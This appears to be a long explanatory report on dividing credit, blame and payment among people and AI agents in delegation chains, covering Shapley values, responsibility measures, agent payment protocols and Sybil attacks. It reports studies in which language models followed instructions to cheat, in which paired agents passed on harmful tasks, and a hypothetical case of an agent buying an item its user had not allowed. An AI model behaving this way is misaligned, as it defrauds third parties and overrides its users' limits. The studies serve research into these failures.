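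Machines can also make it easier to be dishonest. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, showed participants ten die rolls and paid them from one cent for reporting a 1 to six cents for reporting a 6, so lying was profitable. Of the 597 participants, some reported the rolls themselves and the others instructed a simple program to do it:

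| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The last figure needs some caution because the dial had seven settings and only full accuracy counted as honest. A person who set it at random would have seemed honest one time in seven. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers. A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results.

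A vague goal lets people get a dishonest result without asking for one. Ben would do something similar by telling his AI agent to find the most impressive figures it could for under $200. He would not have told it to buy stale data, but his ignorance would be deliberate, and Thompson does not accept deliberate ignorance as an excuse.

Köbis and colleagues also had participants write instructions in ordinary language, for either a person or a language model. In the die task, they found no evidence that participants asked models to cheat more often than they asked people. But people followed only roughly 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed about 95% in the die task and 60% in a game about evading tax. These models are now old, and current ones may behave differently. Still,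 an employee who refuses to remove the dates from a dataset can stop a fraud, and a firm that replaces her with software may lose that protection.

Delegation can also make people less selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where players must jointly contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of such work, notes that participants who programmed a strategy in advance kept aiming for the shared target and seemed less affected by a bad first round. In this game, programming a strategy committed people to cooperating, whereas the dial in the die task let people cheat without saying so.

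### Does it help to warn an AI agent that it will be responsible?

*Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 49 harmful tasks, first alone and then in pairs, where one AI agent received the task and could delegate it to the other. DeepSeek-V3.2 fully carried out 30.61% of the tasks alone and 77.55% in a pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 20.41% alone to 4.08% in a pair, so delegation does not make every model less safe.

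The researchers then warned the delegating AI agent that the system would log everything the other agent did, trace it back and hold the delegator responsible. With this warning, the DeepSeek model passed on 3 tasks (6.12%) with their harmful purpose intact, down from 32 (65.31%). Removing a line about getting the job done from the instructions, without adding any warning, cut the rate to 28.57%, so pressure to finish the task was part of the original problem.

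The researchers tried the warning on only one other model, and there the pair carried out more of the harmful tasks with the warning than without it. Ben would therefore have to test such a warning on his own system before relying on it.

Ying and colleagues call the original behaviour "responsibility diffusion", a term researchers also use for people who feel less responsible when they delegate. But if a model's output changes when its instructions change, that is not evidence that the model feels responsible. It also tells us little about how people would react, since they can lose money or a job if they ignore a warning. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, the threat of punishment made people delegate more, because the receivers mostly punished whoever made the final choice. The warning to the models described the opposite rule, under which responsibility returns to the delegator.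 Researchers would have to test that rule on people to learn whether it would make Ben choose his suppliers more carefully.

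## How can each person's share of a result be calculated?

Suppose that Ana's report is excellent and that Ben, Chen and Dana agree to divide her $1,000 according to what each contributed. They also agree on what the report would have been worth to her if some of them had not taken part:

| Who takes part | Value of the report |
|---|---|
| Ben alone | $400 |
| Ben and Chen | $700 |
| Ben and Dana | $600 |
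| Ben, Chen and Dana | $1,000 |
| Anyone without Ben | $0 |

A simple method called leave-one-out pays each person the value the report would lose without them. Without Chen, the report would be worth $600 instead of $1,000, so Chen gets $400. By the same reasoning, Dana gets $300 and Ben gets $1,000. The total is $1,700, $700 more than Ana paid, because the method counts the value that people create together once for each of them.

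### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a method that avoids this. If the participants joined one at a time, each would add some value to the group already there, called their marginal contribution. That amount depends on who joined earlier, so each participant's credit, called their Shapley value, is the average of their marginal contributions over every possible joining order.

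| Order of joining | Ben adds | Chen adds | Dana adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, Chen, Dana | $400 | $300 | $300 |
| Ben, Dana, Chen | $400 | $400 | $200 |
| Chen, Ben, Dana | $700 | $0 | $300 |
| Chen, Dana, Ben | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Dana, Ben, Chen | $600 | $400 | $0 |
| Dana, Chen, Ben | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| **Average** | **$683.33** | **$183.33** | **$133.33** |

The general formula for participant i is:

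φ(i) = sum, over every group S that lacks i, of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of participants, |S| is the size of the group, and v is the value function, which gives the worth of any group's work. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. In one of the six orders, only Ben arrives before Chen, and Chen adds $300. In two orders, Ben and Dana both arrive before Chen, and Chen adds $400. In the other three, Chen arrives before Ben and adds nothing. So Chen's share is $300 × 1/6 + $400 × 2/6 = $183.33.

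*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026), which proposes using the Shapley value to price the work of AI agents, lists the four properties that no other rule combines:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole value.
- **Symmetry:** two participants who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- **Null player:** a participant who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
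- **Additivity:** if Ana buys two reports, each person's share of the pair is the sum of their shares of each.

The first three are easy to accept as conditions of fairness, but additivity is mainly convenient. None of them depends on effort or skill, so a freelancer who finds the warning about hotels by luck would get as much as one who finds it through hours of careful checking.

Ben can produce $400 of the $1,000 alone. Working with Chen adds $300, working with Dana adds $200, and the last $100 requires all three. Splitting each amount equally among the people needed to produce it is a shortcut that gives the same shares as the table. Ben's share is so large because he is needed for every amount.

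The figures apply only if Ben could have bought from Dana directly. If he can reach her only through Chen, Ben and Dana can produce only the $400 report without Chen. Chen's share then rises to $250, while Ben's falls to $650 and Dana's to $100, which gives Chen another reason to keep Dana's name secret. In 1977, the economist Roger Myerson studied games like this, in which cooperation depends on who is connected to whom.

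### Estimating the value of reports that nobody wrote

Ben, Chen and Dana produced only one report, so somebody has to estimate what the other groups would have produced. With AI agents, it is at least possible to rerun the job with one agent missing, which is hard with a human team.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this for every group. The method replays the original run up to the first turn of an AI agent that is missing from the group. From there, the agents in the group write new messages, while the missing agents' turns are either left blank or filled by a fixed standard model. An evaluator then scores the final result from 0 to 1. An agent's share can be negative if the others do better without it. The researchers have not yet tested the method.

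Chance can affect any rerun because a language model can give different answers to the same question. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore reruns a step repeatedly and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. It also offers a Shapley estimate for steps that affect each other. Its tests used synthetic cases, where the true cause was known.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses SHARP, a method that needs less computation, to train teams in which a planner gives subtasks to workers. A worker's credit is the accuracy of the full run minus the accuracy with that worker masked. This is leave-one-out, although the paper describes it as Shapley-based. The planner gets the average of the workers' positive credits, multiplied by a constant. If the constant were 1, Ben would get $350, the average of Chen's $400 and Dana's $300, although there would be no report without him.

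SHARP works as a training signal. Across four question-answering benchmarks, teams trained with it averaged 32.56 points, compared with 30.81 for the best rival, which gave every AI agent the same reward. On one benchmark, crediting only the planner raised accuracy from 47.00 to 47.60, crediting only the workers raised it to 48.00, and crediting both raised it to 50.76. After training, 12.96% of calls to workers helped and 4.40% did harm. The rest, more than four in five, didn't change whether the answer was right, so a firm that paid its suppliers this way would often pay them nothing.

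Some of those workers may have been useful but replaceable. If two suppliers send Ben the same figures, removing either one doesn't change the result, so leave-one-out gives both zero. The Shapley value gives each some credit, because each adds value in the orders where she arrives before the other. But this method may also reward a supplier for posing as two suppliers.

A contribution does not have to be visible in the final product. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) calculated Shapley values for a system in which AI agents of different sizes propose plans and vote on each other's plans. Without a shared memory, the largest agent always had the highest value because its votes helped to pick good plans. This was true even in settings where the system chose another agent more often to do the work. With a shared memory, the largest agent's value fell and the smaller agents'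 values generally rose.

### Letting software judge the shares

In *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025), AI agents estimate their own contributions and then negotiate. In the simplest test, one player must pull a lever, which loses that player 1, so that the other can open a door and win 10. Neither can win the 10 alone, so each should end up with half of the net 9, which means the winner should give the other player 5.5. Negotiation without this reasoning only sometimes solved the problem. With the full method, both players cooperated and divided the gain roughly in line with the theory.

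A harder test used a simulated software company and compared the rewards with a benchmark that counts each role's code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. For a body mass index calculator, the programmer wrote 45 of the 52 lines of code but got 25% of the reward, below the benchmark range of 30.9% to 47.1%. The chief technology officer also got 25%, above the range of 5.0% to 11.7% for that role. For a painting app, the rewards for both roles were within range. But the benchmark counts output, and one good decision can be worth more than forty lines of code, so a match would not show that the shares reflect what each role added.

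The method's formula is also less than a full Shapley calculation. It uses the same marginal contribution, measured against the whole team, for every possible group, so the average equals that contribution and the result is again leave-one-out. And if the three firms' AI agents estimated their own shares of Ana's money, each firm would have a reason to make its agent overstate its contribution.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes a method that avoids reruns by studying the content that AI agents exchange. A language model traces each point that earns marks in the final answer back to the material that point needed. In the paper's example, one AI agent finds a piece of evidence and a second uses it to write the answer. A third rewrites the evidence, but the answer doesn't need the rewritten version.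 The first two agents each get half the credit and the third gets none. This is the shortcut from Ben's case, with a model deciding which people each amount requires.

The researchers tested the method on 50 medical questions, using exact Shapley values as the standard:

| Method | Agreement with the exact ranking (1 is perfect) | Error | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every group | 1.000 | 0.00 | 95.9 |
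| Leave one out | 0.575 | 15.08 | 54.8 |
| Ask a model to judge the whole run | 0.479 | 12.90 | 13.7 |
| Trace the content | 0.814 | 6.61 | 13.7 |

Tracing the content was clearly the best of the methods that need little computation, but the test was easy because three AI agents answered separate parts of each question independently. In Ana's chain, everyone's work depends on what they receive from someone else.

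A second experiment used more complicated teams. Nobody knew the true shares, so the researchers planted errors in each AI agent's work and checked whether the score fell furthest where the method had assigned the most credit. With medium or strong errors, the average correlation between credit and the fall in score was 0.868. They also found that some AI agents contributed little content but could make the whole system fail when attacked. Credit is therefore a poor guide to possible blame. Chen's AI agent mostly passes figures on, so it might earn little for a good report, but it could ruin the report by mislabelling one column.

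Asking a model who did what can produce badly wrong answers. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), AI agents running on GPT-4.1 Mini were asked to identify where in a chain a required document had gone missing. They blamed the first link in 95% of cases, wherever the omission had occurred. They could leave the answer blank but almost never did. A Claude model gave more informative answers, and current models may do better still. Before accepting a model's answer, Ben should still ask to see its results on cases where the correct answer is known.

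### Why exact shares are expensive

Three participants can form 7 groups of one or more, ten can form 1,023, and twenty can form more than a million. An exact calculation needs a value for each group, and several runs per group if the results vary by chance. Randomly sampling the orders in which participants could join requires fewer runs but gives only an estimate.

Calculating the shares this way for Ana's report would be far too expensive, even with only three firms. Chen and Dana would have to repeat their work for several reports that nobody wants, and then someone would have to judge what each report was worth.

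One way to avoid this is to predict contributions instead of measuring them. *Dynamic Coalition Formation* proposes estimating each AI agent's marginal contribution before it starts work, based on the task, the agent's track record and who else is already involved. Ben's software could use the estimate to decide whether to contact Chen, and the firms could use it to set a price. *Agent Exchange* (2025), a proposal for markets in which AI agents trade services, warns that agents' capabilities change during a collaboration, so a fixed measure of past performance can mislead. Dana would also get only her usual share for an unusually good dataset if her payment were based on a prediction.

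### Who decides what the report is worth?

The formula needs a value function, and whoever supplies it has a lot of influence over the shares. Suppose Ben says his firm's report would have been worth $700 without any help, $850 with only Chen's help and $800 with only Dana's. The total is still $1,000, but Ben's share rises to $841.67, and Chen's and Dana's fall by half, to $91.67 and $66.67. No calculation can show that Ben is exaggerating, because the reports he is valuing were never written.

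Papers on AI agents usually use a score from a benchmark or marking scheme in place of money. Jiang and colleagues use a marking scheme to set the value of each point in the answer. If a scheme for market reports gave most of its marks for coverage and clear writing, the freelancer's warning about hotels would earn few marks, even if Ana thought it was the only part worth paying for. The researchers also excluded items on which their model judge gave inconsistent judgments. Ben and Chen couldn't exclude a part of the report that somebody has to pay for.

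Another choice is what replaces a missing participant. Chen's contribution looks large if removing Chen means that nobody gathers data, but it is zero if Ben could have used an equally good free tool instead. Yang and colleagues allow the replacement to be either nothing or a standard model, and the two can give very different shares.

*Dynamic Coalition Formation* subtracts each AI agent's running cost from the value, so that an expensive agent does not get full credit for a small improvement in quality. To do this, Ben would need to know Chen's and Dana's costs, which they would probably rather keep secret.

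The people affected should therefore agree on the value function before the work starts, when nobody knows yet whose contribution will matter. Ana's view should count most, since she is the one who uses the report.

### From an AI agent's share to a person's

Most of these papers assign a number to each AI agent but not to the people behind it. This is enough for training software or finding faults, but Ben can't pay an AI agent. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that tracing responsibility must cover the human designers and operators as well as the software.

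Chen's AI agent has a share of $183.33. Chen can claim it because his firm runs the agent and chose its settings. The outside vendor that built the agent can argue that Chen would have had nothing to run without it. At the next step in the chain, Dana's firm, the seller of its shop records and the freelancer who checked those records could all claim part of the $133.33.

The developer of the language model has a claim too. Suppose all three AI agents need the same model, and the developer is added to the calculation as a fourth participant. The developer and Ben then each get $391.67, because no result is possible without both of them, while Chen gets $125 and Dana $91.67. But if a rival model would have been just as good at the same price, the developer's marginal contribution is zero. Both answers follow from the formula, depending on whether "without the developer" means with no model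 at all or with the rival model instead.

In practice, prices settle most of these claims. The model developer charges for use of the model, the vendor charges for its software and the freelancer charges an hourly rate. The operator keeps whatever is left, and takes the loss if the customer refuses to pay. This seems a sensible default for money, since each party agreed to its price and someone has to carry the risk. But prices don't settle who deserves recognition, and a person with little bargaining power may have agreed to a price well below the value she added.

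*AME* (2026) tries to include different kinds of contributor to AI-generated images in one Shapley calculation and convert the results into rights and revenue. To compare contributors, it treats a missing contribution as a degraded version of the process and assigns each group a level of usefulness based on how complete the group is. The shares presumably depend heavily on how the designers set those levels.

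Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, take the same step for harm. They measure a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus the probability if that party's relevant decisions were removed or neutralised. They count the contribution only if a reasonably informed person in that role could have foreseen the harm. Any responsibility the individuals don't bear goes to institutions, such as regulators or certifiers, that could have closed the gap but didn't.

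Suppose Ana's report had a 90% chance of being badly wrong. The chance would have been 10% if Dana's firm had kept the dates, and 50% if Ben had checked them, so their causal contributions are 0.8 and 0.4. Both could have foreseen the harm, so, leaving Chen aside, Dana's firm should bear twice as much as Ben. But the definitions don't determine how much is left for institutions. They allow shares of 60% and 30%, which leave 10%, or 40% and 20%, which leave 40%.

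Hu and colleagues get from software to people by assigning each component to the party that "developed, deployed, or maintained" it. For Chen's AI agent, that could be three different firms. In their worked example, an AI agent browsing the web makes a misdirected search and then leaves for an outside search engine. They attribute the first problem to the developer of a skill (a packaged set of instructions that the AI agent used) for not setting limits on searches, and the second to the platform operator for not restricting navigation. These are reasonable judgements about who should have prevented each problem, but people made them, because a log of clicks doesn't record anyone's duties.

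### A cooperative with one AI agent per member

The step from software to people is much easier if each AI agent represents exactly one person. Yoon (2026), in *Towards Value-Constrained Credit Assignment in Fully Delegated AI Cooperatives*, proposes such an arrangement for people who pool data to train a shared model and sell its services. Each member gives an AI agent her data and a profile of her values, such as a ban on military uses. It then goes through four steps:

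1. It works out how the member's data would change the model.
2. It filters out any part of the change that conflicts with her values.
3. The cooperative measures how much the rest would improve the model's performance on shared test data if it were the only change.
4. The cooperative adds up these improvements over a period and divides the revenue accordingly.

The revenue formula raises each member's total to a power of 1 or more before calculating the shares. If three members have totals of 5, 3 and 2 and the revenue is $1,000, they receive $500, $300 and $200 with a power of 1, and about $658, $237 and $105 with a power of 2. A higher power makes the payments more unequal, so the members would have to decide how much inequality they want.

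Yoon reports no experiments, and the formulas have gaps. Because the cooperative tests each change alone, two members with identical data both get full credit for it, whereas leave-one-out makes the opposite mistake and gives neither any credit. The formula also doesn't account for a member whose changes make the model worse overall. If the power is 2, squaring her negative total makes it positive, so the cooperative would pay her for the damage. Setting negative totals to zero would fix that.

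The filter may also cost a member money if she has strict principles, because she earns nothing for a change that her own values rule out. That may be acceptable if she knows it when she joins. Ana's chain is a harder case because nobody in it joined a cooperative, and several firms are behind each AI agent.

### Degrees of responsibility

Methods for finding failures, including *BLADE* (2026), generally identify one culprit instead of dividing the blame. Yang and colleagues use Shapley values only for successful runs and look for the first error in failed ones.

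Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome with several causes as 1 ÷ (k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the outcome to depend on that person alone. If a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, five others must switch before one more vote matters, so k is 5 and each has a degree of 1/6. Someone who was not a cause has a degree of 0.

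Chen's excuse about the reseller fails under this measure, as it does under Thompson's test. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first. Her throw is a cause even though Billy's would have broken the bottle anyway. Her degree of responsibility is 1 or 1/2, depending on which alternative situations the person building the model chooses to allow, a choice someone must also make with the value function.

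In the case of the stale figures, Ana would have had a better report if any one of Dana's manager, Chen or Ben had acted differently, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. These degrees add up to 3, so they are not shares. Dividing them by 3 would give each person a third, so the manager, who deceived people, would have the same share as Ben, who was only careless. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and note that moral judgements need them.

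They do account for what people knew, through a separate measure, degree of blame. This is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting, averaged over the situations she considered possible. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each thought the live bullet was equally likely to be in any rifle, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

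Suppose Ben thought one dataset in twenty was stale. His degree of blame is then 1/20. But the missing dates might have led a more careful person to put the chance at one in two, which gives 1/2. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case of a doctor who doesn't know about a drug's side effects but should. The calculation is the same either way, so the argument is about whether to use Ben's estimate or the more careful person's.

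*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that degrees of responsibility broadly match how people assign responsibility. The measure is therefore a useful check on intuition, especially when many people contributed to a result and each claims their part was too small to matter.

### Accountability weights

*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) proposes a formula for delegation chains. Each hop has a delegation degree between 0 and 1, the fraction of decision-making authority passed to the next AI agent. At 0 the sender keeps all control, and at 1 the receiver acts without review. An AI agent's accountability weight is the authority that reached it multiplied by the fraction it kept.

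If Ana passes on 0.9 of the authority, Ben 0.8 and Chen 0.5, the weights are:

| Person | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 − 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Ben | 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) | 0.18 |
| Chen | 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) | 0.36 |
| Dana | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.36 |

These add up to 1. However, Sun's definition gives no weight to the first delegator, Ana, and the paper's lemma is wrong that the other weights add up to 1. They add up to 0.90, the fraction that she passed on. Including the 0.10 that she kept corrects the mistake.

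Sun also proves an upper limit on the weight that any one AI agent can bear and suggests that this limit could help with questions of liability. In this chain, the limit is 1 − (1 − 0.9)³ = 0.999, which rules out almost nothing. Ana passed on at most 0.9, so it is clear even without the theorem that nobody further down can have more than that. Sun has planned experiments but has not yet reported any.

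The more serious objection is that the weights measure how much authority each person passed on, while blame depends on whether they were careless. Suppose Ben stops reviewing anything and passes all of his authority to Chen. Ben's weight falls from 0.18 to 0, and Chen's and Dana's rise to 0.45 each. Ben then gets none of the blame, even though Ana would complain that he stopped reviewing. The weights are also the same whether Dana's manager hid the dates or made an honest mistake, and whether or not Chen asked for them.

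Under Tomašev and colleagues' rule, whoever accepts a task is responsible for all of it, which gives Ben a better incentive. Delegation degrees could still be worth recording, because anyone who divides fault needs to know who could have acted differently.

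## How should payment pass along a chain when participants can invent extra identities?

Firms seldom calculate Shapley values before they pay each other. Ana pays Ben's firm $1,000, Ben's firm buys figures from Chen's firm for, say, $250, and Chen's firm buys a dataset from Dana's for $150. Each firm keeps the difference between what it receives and what it pays, and nobody has to agree on what the report would have been worth without Chen's contribution.

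### What the payment systems record

When AI agents do the buying, sellers and banks want proof that someone allowed it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this through signed statements called mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a checkout mandate, which covers what an AI agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which covers how it may pay. Ben approves the exact purchase if he is at his desk, or signs "open" mandates in advance if he will be away, with limits such as "sales figures, up to $300". When Chen's firm offers figures for $250, Ben's AI agent signs "closed" mandates for that one purchase. Chen's firm checks the order against Ben's limits before completing the sale, the payment provider checks the payment, and both return signed receipts.

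These checks have to run in ordinary code, not in a language model, which makes a limit like "up to $300" easy to enforce and a requirement like "reliable figures" hard to enforce.

PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that in April 2026 Google and Mastercard gave AP2 and a related system, Verifiable Intent, to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. Nishant Kaushik, the Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that AP2 sets out how a user's consent reaches the other parties, and Verifiable Intent turns that consent into evidence that a bank or merchant can check for itself.

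x402, which began at Coinbase and now belongs to a foundation with forty founding members, is simpler. A server answers a request by stating its price, and the buyer's software repeats the request with a signed payment attached. According to Coinbase, the signature covers the amount, the recipient, the payment network and an expiry time, so nobody can alter these afterwards. An optional extension adds a signed offer and receipt. Payments settle in about a second and cost so little that a firm can charge for a single database query.

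Neither system tracks payments along a chain. AP2's current version does not cover one AI agent passing a mandate to another, so Chen's purchase from Dana needs its own authorisation, which does not have to mention Ana's report. Even a single purchase can be hard to reconstruct. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an AI agent that buys a shirt after its user told it to find one but not buy it. The shop has a valid order, the AI company has the instruction and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, S. 5051, would generally require such AI agents to keep records of what they do for users, but it would not expressly require records that connect across companies.

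### Who is left paying for a refund

Suppose Ana discovers that the figures are stale and disputes the charge. If she paid by card, her bank may take the $1,000 back from Ben's firm. Credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an AI agent's purchase, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). A New York enforcement attorney on that panel said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That rule would not settle Ana's case, because Ben's AI agent followed his instructions but used bad data.

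Further down the chain, the money may be unrecoverable. Coinbase warns that standard x402 payments are irreversible, with no chargebacks, so a buyer gets a refund only if the seller sends a new payment. The *Refunds* documentation for MPP, another machine payment protocol, describes the same arrangement for ordinary charges. If Ben refunds Ana and Chen refunds Ben, but Dana refuses to refund Chen, then Ben breaks even and Chen loses the $150 that Dana keeps for the stale figures. AP2's stated aim is to give payment networks evidence for assigning liability, but its specification does not cover how they would resolve a dispute.

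Coinbase accepts that irreversible payment makes buyers responsible for choosing whom they pay. Its software lets Chen cap each payment, cap total spending over a period and restrict his AI agent to named sellers. These controls limit how much Chen can lose but don't recover money he has already lost. He could also hold back part of Dana's fee until Ben accepts the figures, though Dana would then have to trust Chen and Ben to be reasonable.

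### When a price is not enough

A price for each hop works well if buyers can say what they want and check it on arrival. Ben can ask for figures with a source and a date and refuse any that lack them. A price for each hop works less well for effort that nobody ordered, such as the freelancer's warning about hotels, which earned her nothing extra.

If the records show who found the warning, Ben can offer a fixed bonus for any finding that ends up in the report. If people can judge only the finished report, the problem is harder, because any reward for extra care has to go to the group.

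Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) shows why this is difficult. Suppose Ana agrees to pay a bonus equal to whatever extra checking adds to the report's value, and the three firms split it equally. Each firm can do one more hour of checking, which costs it $60 and adds $100 to the bonus. If all three do it, each receives $100 and is $40 better off. But a firm receives only a third of the $100 its own checking adds, so it spends $60 to gain $33.33. Each firm is therefore better off skipping the extra hour whatever the others do, so none of them does it.

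Changing the shares doesn't solve the problem, because a firm needs at least 60% of the bonus before an hour of checking is worth its cost, and three firms can't each have 60%. If the hour cost only $20, equal shares would be enough, so sharing a bonus doesn't stop all effort. Holmström's proof concerns effort that people can vary by small amounts. The last bit of worthwhile effort is worth barely more than it costs, so anyone who receives less than its full value will leave it undone. A team that always divides exactly what it earns can't give every member the full value of their last bit of effort.

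One solution is to sometimes pay the team less than it has earned. Ana could pay $300 if the report reaches a standard that requires all three checks, and nothing otherwise. A firm that skipped its check would save $60 but lose $100. This works only if each firm trusts the others to check, because a firm that checks alone gets no bonus. It also gives Ana a reason to claim that the report fell short, and one honest mistake loses everybody the bonus. For a $1,000 report among strangers, Ben would probably do better to pay for checks that he can inspect.

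Equal shares also let a participant gain by posing as several, a cruder weakness. If Chen's firm signs up as two firms, it gets half the bonus instead of a third. This is called a Sybil attack, and it is a particular worry with AI agents because registering another one can cost almost nothing. *AgentValve* (2026), a design for payments in open AI markets, notes that ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents and tracking their reputations, lists such manipulation as a security risk.

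### Paying people to pass a task on

Sometimes the buyer does not know who can do the job, and a middleman helps by asking around. In 2005 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Prabhakar Raghavan modelled this as a query incentive network. Someone offers her contacts a reward for an answer. A contact who has the answer collects the reward. One who doesn't can offer a smaller reward to his own contacts and keep the difference if the answer comes back through him, and they can do the same with theirs. The more he offers, the more likely he is to get an answer, but the less he keeps if he does.

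The result depends on how many contacts each person has on average. *On Threshold Behavior in Query Incentive Networks* (Arcaute, Kirsch and colleagues, 2007) restates and extends this finding. If one person in n has the answer and people average more than two contacts, the first reward needs to grow only with the logarithm of n, about as fast as the number of hops to the nearest answer. If people average between one and two contacts, the reward has to grow as a power of n, so it rises exponentially with the number of hops.

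Arcaute and colleagues' formulas show where the number two comes from. With an average of b contacts, each further level of the search multiplies the chance of success by about b. A middleman will give up margin to pay for another level only if the better odds make up for it. As a result, each level adds to the reward about 1/(b − 1) times what the previous level added, plus one unit for passing the answer back. With three contacts, every level adds about two units. With 1.5 contacts, the amount added roughly doubles at every level, because one more level improves the odds so little that a middleman needs a larger reward to pay for it. If everyone has exactly one contact, the reward grows even faster, like a factorial.

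The threshold also disappears if the buyer wants the chance of getting no answer to be at most 1/n. The reward must then grow at least as fast as a power of n, no matter how many contacts people have.

Rewards for recruiting had a famous success in 2009, when the US defence research agency DARPA challenged teams to find ten red weather balloons placed around the country. Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues (2010), in *Time Critical Social Mobilization*, describe how their team at MIT won in 8 hours and 52 minutes, after recruiting almost 4,400 people in about a day and a half. The team set aside $4,000 for each balloon. The finder got $2,000, the finder's recruiter got $1,000, that person's recruiter got $500, and so on up the chain. Each payment was half the previous one, so the total for a balloon could never reach $4,000.

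The finder gets $2,000 however long the chain is, so she has no reason to cut out her recruiter by signing up directly. But she can gain an extra $1,000 by signing up a false identity as her recruit and reporting the balloon through it, because she then collects $2,000 as the finder and $1,000 as the finder's recruiter.

| False identities | The finder collects | Her real recruiter gets |
|---|---|---|
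| 0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $3,000 | $500 |
| 2 | $3,500 | $250 |
| 3 | $3,750 | $125 |

With enough identities she would get almost the whole $4,000. Pickard and colleagues found no successful attack of this kind in their data and suggest that the contest may have been too short for people to spot the opportunity. Their result is therefore weak evidence that a permanent market would be safe, since software there would have time to look for the best-paid way to do a job.

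### One AI agent registered as two

Chen can use a similar trick under the Shapley value, which splits each part of the $1,000 equally among those needed to produce it and so gave Ben $683.33, Chen $183.33 and Dana $133.33.

Now Chen registers his AI agent as two agents, one that finds the figures and one that decodes them. Neither is useful without the other. The report is the same, but every amount that depended on Chen now depends on both of his identities.

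| Amount | Who is needed | Ben | Chen's two identities together | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | Ben | $400 | $0 | $0 |
| $300 | Ben and both identities | $100 | $200 | $0 |
| $200 | Ben and Dana | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| $100 | Ben, both identities and Dana | $25 | $50 | $25 |
| **$1,000** | | **$625** | **$250** | **$125** |

Chen gains $66.67 without doing any extra work, $58.33 of it from Ben and $8.33 from Dana. If he uses k identities and all of them are needed, his share is $300 × k/(k + 1) + $100 × k/(k + 2). Ten identities would bring him about $356, and as k grows his share approaches $400, the whole amount that the report would lose without him.

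*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) gives a general formula for the gain when a result needs all n participants. A participant who poses as k participants multiplies their share by nk/(n + k − 1). With three participants, posing as two multiplies the share by 1.5, from a third to a half, as with the equal bonus.

Whether the trick works depends on what the extra identity appears to do. If Chen's second AI agent added nothing to any group, it would get nothing. If he registered two identical agents, each able to do the whole job, his total would fall to $116.67, because each would make the other less necessary. In *Pool Formation in Oceanic Games* (2025), a few large investors and a mass of tiny ones put stakes into pools. Dividing the rewards by Shapley value gives the large investors no reason to split their stakes among false names. Chen's case differs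 because each of his identities can block all the work that needs him, while an investor who splits a stake has less under each name.

Another formula, the Banzhaf value, averages a participant's marginal contribution over every possible group, counting each group equally. Chen gets $175 in total whether he appears as one participant or two, and he would get less with three necessary identities, so he gains nothing by splitting. But Banzhaf values don't have to add up to the total being shared. Here they add up to $975 before the split and $875 after it. If Ben, Chen and Dana scale them up to share out the full $1,000, splitting raises Chen's payment from $179.49 to $200.

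### What it costs to keep false identities out

The simplest protection is to go back to a price for each hop. If Chen's firm poses as two firms that trade with each other, Ben still pays $250 for the figures. *Sybil-proof Mechanisms in Query Incentive Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2013) proves a version of this for Kleinberg and Raghavan's network. Someone who has the answer keeps the whole reward on offer, and false identities can't increase it. Someone who doesn't have it could use false identities to take several margins, but he could keep the same amount under his own name by offering the next person less. The proof assumes that anyone who receives several answers picks one at random to pass on.

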